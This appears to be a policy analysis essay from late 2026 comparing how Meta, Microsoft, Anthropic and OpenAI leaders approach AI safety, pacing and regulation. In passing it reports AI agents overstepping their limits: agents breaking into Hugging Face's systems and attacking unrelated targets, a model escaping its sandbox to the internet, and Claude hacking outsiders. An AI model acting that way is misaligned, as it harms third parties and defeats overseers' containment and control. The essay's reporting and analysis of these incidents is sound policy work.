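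Three days earlier, Meta had launched its most capable models and kept their weights private (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads the company's superintelligence work, said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

None of this breaks a promise, since Zuckerberg had said only that Meta would open "some" models, and customers can still pay to use Muse Wonder. But if security is a reason to withhold the best weights, spreading a capability as widely as possible is not always the safest choice, even for Meta. Meta may also have had a commercial reason. Bernoff, in *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”*, argued that companies which are behind always favour openness, because it erodes the leaders' advantage.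 A company following that strategy would open its older models and close any it thought could compete at the top, as Meta did in October, though a company acting out of sincere caution would look the same from outside.

### Suleyman's limits on what AI may do

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had proposed almost the reverse nine months before Zuckerberg's long letter. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asks how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and reports that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer. He distinguishes containing a system, which means securing and controlling it, from aligning it, which means making it care enough about humans not to harm them. He thinks developers would have to keep doing both forever.

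So Suleyman wants to build a different kind of system, which he calls *humanist superintelligence*. It would mostly work on particular problems, with real restrictions on how much it does by itself. His model is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases and human doctors solved about 20% at most. He thinks a series of such specialists would be easier to contain than one system that could do everything. He puts avoiding harm before accelerating, and insists that "the order is key".

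This would be a real sacrifice if Microsoft kept to it, because customers will pay for AI that can do many things unsupervised. Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". But he sets no limit on autonomy that an outsider could check, and he names no product that Microsoft will forgo. One of his three main applications is an AI companion for everyone that helps people learn, act and be productive. This is not a narrow specialty, and it sounds a lot like Zuckerberg's personal agent.

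The essay was also a launch announcement. Fortune (2025) reported that an agreement with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing its own artificial general intelligence and capped the size of the models it could train. With those restrictions gone, Suleyman was recruiting for a new superintelligence team, and *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (Axios, 2025) described the company as trying to catch up. A newcomer that can't yet claim to have the most capable model has a reason to advertise its models' controllability instead.

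### What a word count can and cannot show

PPC Land counted how often certain words appear in Zuckerberg's August letter. "Balance of power" appears 23 times, while "advertising", "Facebook", "Instagram" and the names of competing labs never appear. The only sum of money mentioned is a $50,000 bonus for teachers near a Meta datacentre in Louisiana, although the company had just spent $31.08 billion on capital projects in one quarter. "Will" appears 95 times and "should" 30 times, often in advice to governments or the whole industry.

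The omission of advertising matters more than most omissions would in a letter about the future of humanity, because advertising bears on Zuckerberg's central promise. He defines alignment as helping each person achieve "their goals, not ours", but he doesn't say whose goals an agent would serve if its user asked for cheap running shoes while a shoe company was paying Meta to promote expensive ones. PPC Land also noted that Meta's automated advertising tools, which do work that human media buyers used to do, were bringing in more than $75 billion a year. That fits poorly with his claim that superintelligence will matter most for invention and not for automation.

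Counting the word "safety" is much less useful. Suleyman spends much of his essay on safety but uses the word only twice, because he usually writes about containment, control and limits. The word appears eight times in Zuckerberg's August letter and once in his 2025 letter, so by total count he would rank as caring most. His short 2025 letter uses the word more often for its length than the long August one, but it doesn't define its "novel safety concerns".

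Suleyman and Zuckerberg also mean different things by "safety." Suleyman thinks it depends on what an AI system can do and whether people can control it, while Zuckerberg thinks it depends mostly on how many people have one. If Microsoft built a medical superintelligence, contained it well and kept it for its own researchers, the result would meet Suleyman's standard but come close to what Zuckerberg calls the most dangerous scenario. If Meta gave a billion people agents that could do almost anything, Zuckerberg would see a healthy balance of power, but Suleyman would see a billion systems that need to be contained.

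## The pacing essays of September and November 2026

Until the summer of 2026, nothing in Amodei's essays required Anthropic to slow down. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and Part 2 on 30 November. He uses *pacing* to mean slowing the growth of model capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. In September he committed Anthropic to letting outsiders watch it work, and in November he announced delays that reduced its lead over competitors.

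### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei gave two reasons in the September essay. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results, and he thought companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all".

Amodei's other reason is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, and sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He is more worried about a later group of agents that is just as misaligned but more capable. Within 6 to 12 months, he thinks, such a group might be able to take over the whole internet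 with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and he wants each company to act as though the OpenAI incident had been its own.

His forecast assumes that models become more capable while their alignment stays as bad as it was. That may be too gloomy, since every lab had strong reasons to fix whatever went wrong. But Anthropic had described in earlier safety reports two of the faults behind its own incidents, and knowing about them hadn't prevented the incidents.

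Amodei also explains why he didn't want a slowdown when campaigners proposed pausing AI in 2023. He saw nothing useful to do with the extra time, because the models of the day were too weak to deceive or hack anyone. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but governments didn't need dangerous models to start on much of what he now wants, and they could have spent the years since 2023 setting up inspectors and drafting laws.

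Puel's (2026) *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* contrasts the essay with Amodei's position in January, when he thought a slowdown fundamentally impossible because authoritarian states would carry on. Neither of his new reasons answers that argument, because they make speed look more dangerous but don't show that China would slow down too. Pressure from employees may also have influenced him. Fortune (2026) reports that in July Amodei signed a statement on pacing along with more than 1,200 employees of AI labs. A few days before the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

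### Three steps, and the limit that China sets

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, who would work inside every frontier company with the kind of access employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

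Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and would need a way to verify that everyone complied. He adds that the steps needn't happen strictly in this order.

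The evaluators matter mainly because they make the other steps believable. If two labs promised each other to train nothing above a certain size before the spring, each would have reason to suspect cheating, because neither could see into the other's datacentres. Evaluators working inside both labs could check. But monitoring a company doesn't slow it down, and in September Anthropic had agreed to let outsiders verify a slowdown but had not yet promised to slow down.

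Amodei still rejects a full stop. In Part 2 he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Parekh, he thinks American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so under his January ranking, companies can delay for safety by that long at most. Unlike in January, he now wants them to use that time.

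He also wants to lengthen the lead over China. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that, besides the export controls he has long supported, he wants limits on Chinese companies' remote use of datacentres and action against *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. He also wants to cooperate with China on safety, and he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing for reporting incidents. The two aims can coexist, as they did when the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while keeping advanced technology from it. But a Chinese official might reasonably suspect that an American request to slow down is also meant to hold China back.

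### Nine hours of agreement

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day the first essay appeared. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) lists Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX is spending heavily on AI, as agreeing in social media posts. Parekh adds Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington then called it all a hoax. Zuckerberg replied a few days later that labs already have enough reason to make their models safe.

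In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described the labs' difficulty as one in which everyone would be better off cooperating, but each participant does worse by cooperating alone. A chief executive in that position can sincerely say that the whole industry should slow down, even while sure that it never will. Publishing the posts therefore required almost no sacrifice, but it may have some effect later, because an executive who has publicly asked for a slower pace will find it more awkward to lobby against a law that requires one.

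Altman could at least point to some actions. He told interviewers in July that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had made OpenAI pause its own training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described this more narrowly, as a pause in parts of the company's frontier-model development. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused again in September after the sandbox escape, in which a model reached the internet without permission. OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet its safety requirements. Both training pauses followed security failures, so they are stronger evidence that OpenAI will stop after something goes wrong than that it would stop beforehand.

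Much less is known about Google DeepMind. Besides his September post, Hassabis has called for a watchdog over AI, which is the fullest statement of the company's position. This puts him closer to Amodei than to Zuckerberg on who should decide, since a watchdog would let somebody outside the labs check them. But his call leaves open what Google DeepMind would do until a watchdog exists. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that on 29 November, the day before Part 2, the company credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. This didn't break a promise, because Hassabis had agreed that everyone should slow down but hadn't promised to go first.

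Anthropic didn't slow down first that autumn either. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a monitoring group's finding that the company was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. Around the same time, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Amodei had warned in September that progress would "still seem fast", and the only step he had committed the company to was the evaluators. Even so, he was the best-known advocate of slowing down, and in eleven weeks he had announced nothing that would slow his own company.

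### The law Amodei asks for

In Part 2 he proposed a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, built on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks every time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test models for biological and cyber risks and for loss of control. The government could halt a model's training and internal use as well as its release.
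3. Every frontier company would take in embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds until their safety and security had improved to match.

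The power to halt training is new since June, and it partly answers Amadori's objection that a check at release could come too late. Amodei also considered slowing development by limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei is open to this but more enthusiastic about thresholds, because a company that wants to pass one has a reason to build safer technology.

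He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that followed the federal rules would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with him on both points. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would probably ask for a single national rule that also shielded it from lawsuits. A company also risks little by asking for a strict law that has no chance of passing, but this one had some chance, because the Democrats had just won Congress and their leader in the House had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority.

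The waiting period is the most original of the five. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement can mean AI writing code for filtering data or making the arithmetic on Anthropic's chips more efficient, which it already does. It can also mean a model building its successor, and that one the next, without any human understanding how. He doesn't think AI can do this yet, but he thinks it may soon, and that no company should let it. With a waiting period, regulators would only have to check whether a company used a certain model for a certain kind of research before a certain date, rather than judge how much of AI's help is too much.

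Someone would still have to decide which models count as significantly more capable. OpenAI had proposed perplexity as a common measure, but on 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that it isn't enough alone. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes his reasons. Perplexity and the closely related *loss* reflect only what a model gains in pretraining, the first stage of training. They don't reflect what it gains in the next stage, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

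Kaplan also thinks that labs could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. He thinks a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of misalignment. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The index is Anthropic's own, but his examples seriously weaken the case for using a single number.

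David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, accused Amodei of *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. He noted that a draft bill from Anthropic applied to models trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, which he put at about 1% of what frontier models use, and argued that small companies couldn't afford to comply. Kaplan's post partly answers this objection. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the higher threshold in California's law would miss them. Whether a low threshold burdens startups depends on the law's other provisions, such as the exemption in Amodei's June plan for companies with little AI revenue or research spending.

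### The delays Anthropic chose for itself

In Part 2, Amodei describes three separate delays that some press coverage conflated. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, and this delayed some launches. It also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

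The pretraining delay is the most revealing, because by Amodei's account nothing forced it. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he told readers no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Nobody could sue Anthropic over a model it hadn't begun to train, whereas a company might hold back a model with poor safeguards simply to avoid lawsuits. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up about half of it.

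Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened. Shareholders may have valued the caution, or they may have been pleased to learn that the company had models too capable for its existing safeguards. One morning's trading doesn't prove much, but it makes it harder to present the delay as a great commercial sacrifice.

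Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety and security work, with no date for their return. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of capabilities research. This may be a bigger sacrifice than the six weeks, because few people know how to train frontier models. Anthropic also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This security work is weaker evidence of the company's priorities, because a company that cared only about profit would also protect its models from theft.

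By early December 2026, the main promises and actions from that autumn stood like this:

| Promise or action | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Done | Followed a security failure in September |
| Anthropic restricts staff use of a frontier model | Done | Amodei disclosed it afterwards |
| Anthropic moves dozens of staff to safety and security | Done | More than 100 others still moving |
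| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Begun | METR, SecureBio and Accenture; Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Begun | OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in November; it can request delays in publication |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Begun | Runs until January at least |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Begun | Lasts until its misuse classifiers improve |
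| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Only stated | Applies after each new frontier model finishes training |
| Anthropic extends the pretraining delay if progress is poor | Only stated | Anthropic will judge the progress |
| The five legal principles | Only stated | Congress would have to act |
| A slower pace across the industry | Only stated | Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed in posts |
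| Coordination with China | Mostly only stated | The two governments have an incident hotline |

Parekh adds that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments, so the company could drop them without breaking its word.

### Whether fourteen days is enough

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day waiting period is absurdly short. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After Part 2, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 85 km/h would have been more accurate. He supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to get beyond Anthropic's control, in which case the waiting periods would give humanity only 84 more days.

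Häggström makes clear that even this is generous, because he assumes that research stops completely during the wait, whereas Anthropic can keep using the previous model. If the new model does research twice as fast, Anthropic gets as much done in two weeks with the old one as in one week with the new one, so a two-week wait delays its research by only a week.

By the same arithmetic, the law that Amodei proposes would add six waits of 60 to 90 days, or 12 to 18 months in total, which is close to the extra "year or two" he hoped for in September. But that is also more than the 6 to 12 months by which he thinks American labs lead China. Unless export controls held China back for longer, or China adopted a similar rule, a company that waited this long might lose the lead that Amodei refuses to give up. He could reply that the real delay would be shorter because companies would still have their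 older models, but then the gain for safety would be smaller too.

Amodei defends the 14-day wait as a first step that Anthropic may lengthen. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. It also gives people some time to study the model first, and Anthropic could use it for safety research while they wait. The argument has some merit. The faster a new model does research, the more Anthropic gives up by leaving it idle, so the rule would matter most if self-improvement sped up sharply. Still, 14 days is a very loose speed limit. As many as 26 models a year could each help build the next, compared with only about four if the wait were 90 days.

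Häggström would object even to a much longer wait. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay the destruction, whatever its competitors do, and he wants the labs to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Amodei answers that others would carry on. If Anthropic's competitors are a few months behind, its withdrawal might gain the world a few months, plus whatever effect such a dramatic gesture had on governments and the public. But the world would lose whatever good Anthropic does by being at the front. Amodei thinks it does a great deal of good there, because of what he calls the race to the top.

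### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a successful company with good safety practices puts pressure on the others to copy them. He adds that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that, once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

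He admits "a real tension" in this strategy. The strategy works best for the company in the lead, but staying in the lead also speeds up everybody else. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and other companies copy both its racing and its safety practices. This might be worth doing if its best practices were good enough to make superintelligence safe, but he considers them "woefully inadequate". He agrees that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that it will also be enough for much more powerful ones. He also points out that Amodei says a company can encourage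 good practices from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front. And he doubts the recruitment story a little, since someone who wants a job at Anthropic has an obvious reason to praise its values.

In September, Karpf (2026) had already questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether Amodei and his industry should set the pace at all. He observed that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell its shares. A company in the lead has the most to gain from rules that make everyone slow down. This is a good reason to be suspicious of Amodei's proposals for the whole industry, but it doesn't explain the six-week delay, which only Anthropic has to bear.

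The embedded evaluators are the best recent evidence for the race to the top. On 12 September, Anthropic promised to accept them, and about two months later OpenAI announced its own. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI, but in the meantime the White House had recommended similar steps to the whole industry, and OpenAI also had to respond to its own security failures. OpenAI may have influenced Anthropic too, since Amodei mentions in a footnote to Part 2 that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment since the summer. The 14-day wait will be a harder test of his theory, because a competitor that copied it would have to give up research time with its best model.

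## The October 2026 dispute over Anthropic's record

Five weeks after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, the news site Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates complained that it was far weaker than the rules Amodei had asked for in his essays. One of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, listed nine things Anthropic had said or done that he found hard to reconcile with its reputation. Amodei replied with nine things that he said had made AI safer but disadvantaged the company.

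### What the draft bill would have done

The bill would have required outside evaluators to check frontier labs' models for catastrophic risks. The evaluators would have registered with the US Commerce Department and reported any imminent risk within 72 hours (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A lab could have paid its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) pointed out that evaluators would have needed no licence and could have certified themselves. He quoted Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI, who expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

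To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to build its own case and convince a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noticed that the court wouldn't have to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

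The word "imminent" could matter a lot. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives a novice usable help in making a pathogen, but nobody knows of anyone planning to make one. Most people would want the model withdrawn, but the developer's lawyers could argue, perhaps successfully, that no attack is imminent.

The bill would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. Hashim lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would displace. State legislatures and courts would have lost the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought the bill would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a model.

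Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That bill overrides many of the same state laws, but it sets standards for evaluators and doesn't stop states from suspending a model. Hashim preferred Anthropic's draft on companies' security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had described the company's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, but by October the FRONTIER Act was stricter than Anthropic's draft on two of the most important points.

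The draft compares with Amodei's essays and Anthropic's June statement to Congress as follows:

| What Amodei or Anthropic had asked for | What the draft contained |
|---|---|
| Qualified outsiders test the largest models (June) | Outside evaluators, who could certify themselves |
| The government can block or reverse a release (June) | The Commerce Department has to persuade a court that serious harm is imminent |
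| The power to block covers four dangers, including automated AI research (June) | Three grounds for blocking, and automated AI research is not one of them |
| Companies protect model weights and report incidents promptly (June) | Security rules that Hashim thought good, and a 72-hour deadline for evaluators |
| State laws stand unless Congress passes a "rigorous" one (June) | Several kinds of state law fall |
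| Embedded evaluators and limits on pace (September) | Left out |

The draft follows the June essay in outline but is weaker wherever somebody would have to overrule Anthropic. Some of this weakness has a basis in the essay, which asked for protections against officials who might abuse the power to block. The essay offers less basis for the draft's rigidity. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Yet Amodei had written in June that much harsher measures might be necessary relatively soon.

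### How Anthropic explained it

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the draft put the company's June framework into legislative language because officials wanted to know what it would look like as a bill. He added that the ideas in the September essay were so new that his team was still working out whether they could become law.

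Cimino argued that Congress should override state laws in a "scalpel-like" way, and promised to revise wording that was "not precise enough". He said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't also constrain regulation. He wanted courts to be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as they can act on urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but only after applying a meaningful standard. He said the damage thresholds came straight from California law and conceded that it was probably time to reconsider them.

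Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards. He also pointed out that officials might have no way to see inside a lab except through an evaluator the lab had picked.

Amodei gave his own account in early December, in a long reply to a critic on X. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) printed it in full in Chinese. He wrote that congressional offices had asked for the framework in legal form and that he told his team to go ahead, to show that Anthropic meant what it had published. He regarded the text as one piece of a long process, not even a first draft of a complete law. He took responsibility for two mistakes by the company, which had made the text look like a finished bill and had written the part on state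 laws too broadly. He said he hadn't read it himself because it wasn't a serious attempt to get a law passed.

He contrasted this with 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. For several weeks he spent hours a day on SB 1047 while running a company of 500 people. He wrote alternative versions of the bill himself, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. He said he would have read every word of the October draft twice if it had been a comparable effort.

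This explanation is believable. It makes the draft weaker evidence of Amodei's personal views and his essays weaker evidence of what Anthropic will ask for. He wrote the essays himself but only authorized the draft, and the text that reached Congress treated the states quite differently from the essays. Lawmakers who received it could not have known that he hadn't read it.

Amodei still defends the role of the courts. He argues that an agency free to block models may never develop a rigorous procedure and may end up approving too much, while an agency that has to justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more careful and, in practice, often stricter. This argument has some merit, but it supports making officials explain themselves, which they would also have to do if the court reviewed a block after they had imposed it. It doesn't justify keeping a possibly dangerous model available while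 the judge decides.

In the same reply, he also claims that Anthropic's advocacy has everywhere matched its published frameworks and essays exactly. This is hard to reconcile with his admission about the state laws. He credits Anthropic with a key role in passing an Illinois law that he calls the country's strongest on AI. If he means SB 315, his own company's draft would have overridden it.

### Calvin's nine items and Amodei's nine

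On 19 October Calvin wrote that Anthropic's response to the backlash was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, as Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported. He wanted to know what kind of company Anthropic was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out the nine items Calvin offered as evidence:

1. Anthropic has set up a team to design its own chips.
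2. It has made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power.
3. Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.
4. It spends massive amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research.
5. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy abandons its promises to slow down or stop, whatever others do, if it can't give enough assurance about the risks.
6. It was the first company to supplement such a policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules on how it uses models internally.
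7. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked this back.
8. It commented, after a set of White House accords on AI, that "you can't do safety from second place".
9. It shared the draft bill.

According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Calvin suspected that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's employees would have cited them as proof of greed. Imagining a rival doing the same things is a useful check, since people find innocent explanations more easily for a company they already trust.

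Amodei replied on 21 October. He called the first four items ordinary business and pointed out that they predated his call for a slower pace. He defended the fifth and sixth because he thinks a safety policy needs flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them, though Mowshowitz got the impression that Amodei doesn't think a company should aim to make no mistakes.

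He conceded the items that were easiest to concede. Anthropic had already walked back the letter and promised to rewrite part of the bill, and a remark about second place doesn't bind anyone. The two items he defended concern what Anthropic must do when safety and speed conflict. He may be right to defend them, since a promise to stop can turn out to be badly drafted, and the company had found several of its earlier rules silly in practice. But his admissions deserve less credit than they would if he had admitted a mistake that was still hard to correct.

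The letter may matter more than he acknowledged, because lawmakers depend on labs for most of what they know about such incidents. Casar (2026), a member of the House, had already written to Amodei on 2 September to complain that Anthropic hadn't released the logs he had asked for. He also said it hadn't answered his question about how often models in use inside the company had acted outside their authorized containers in the past year.

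In return for Calvin's list, Amodei named nine acts from the same year that he said far outweighed it:

- its support for SB 53 and other state laws
- strict safeguards against biological weapons
- holding back the Mythos models
- the June essay on policy
- its clash with the Department of War
- its support for export controls
- a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control
- long published safety reports
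- a plan to put 5% of the company's stock into a public benefit fund

These acts vary a lot in strength as evidence. The stock may be worth more than anything else on the list, but shareholders hadn't approved the plan when he mentioned it, and a company can give away stock without delaying a launch. The biological safeguards are more relevant because they block many legitimate researchers, which competitors use as a selling point. But 新智元 notes that an August update had reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests, so this disadvantage had already shrunk considerably.

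SB 53 shows how hard it can be to judge how much a company sacrifices by a particular act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while more modest ones that resemble what companies already do have passed. Complying with SB 53 therefore probably demanded little of Anthropic. When Anthropic was accused in 2025 of wanting to burden startups, Amodei pointed out that it hadn't backed the bill until the bill exempted all but the biggest labs, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported. The political consequences were more substantial. Albergotti's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (2025) reported that the company was annoying White House officials by lobbying against a federal bill to override state AI rules. That lobbying also makes it more surprising that Anthropic's own draft, seventeen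 months later, included preemption.

Amodei's list omits one of the easiest costs to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The group's main opponent planned to spend $125 million. The gift is small for a company that signs deals worth hundreds of billions, and it didn't slow Anthropic's own work.

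### The four months without Mythos

The Mythos delay is probably the best item on Amodei's list, because safety and revenue conflicted. Anthropic had models of this class in February but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and that many organizations used the time to secure their systems.

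Outsiders can check the release date, but they have to take the February date largely on trust. They can't check how much of the delay was a sacrifice. Labs always need some time to test a finished model, so the delay should be measured from when Anthropic would have launched Mythos if it hadn't been worried about hacking, and nobody has published that date. If testing would have taken six weeks anyway, the worry about hacking delayed the release by closer to two and a half months than four. The partners' access makes the sacrifice smaller still. So would any use Anthropic's own researchers made of the model in the meantime, because it could help them build the next one.

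A company that cared only about money might also have delayed the launch for fear of lawsuits and a furious government, though perhaps for less time.

Amodei gives no figure for lost revenue, but a competitor's progress gives a rough sense of the cost. In early October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic first had such models about eight months earlier, and most of its customers couldn't use them for half of that time. This suggests that Anthropic gave up something valuable and that defenders got a useful but short head start.

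### The draft bill as evidence

Calvin's ninth item has one advantage over almost everything else in the dispute because Anthropic didn't write it for the public. The company sent it to a few congressional offices and could reasonably have hoped nobody else would see it. A lab that demanded strict rules in public and weak ones in private would produce a document much like this one.

But a lab making an opening offer would do the same. Cimino had to write something that legislators hostile to regulation might accept, and people who bargain rarely ask for everything they want. Mowshowitz thinks this makes matters worse, since Congress will take a bill that a company circulates as what the company is asking for, and he saw no reason for the most safety-minded lab to begin so low. If Anthropic was compromising, it should also have gained something in return. Yet the FRONTIER Act, which had stricter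 terms for evaluators, had already attracted sponsors from both parties.

Anthropic also had a motive besides profit. Hashim describes the company as protecting itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it. A fair-minded person who had been through that might well want a judge involved. But a law has to work for every lab, and a procedure that protects Anthropic from a vindictive official would also help a careless competitor resist a conscientious official.

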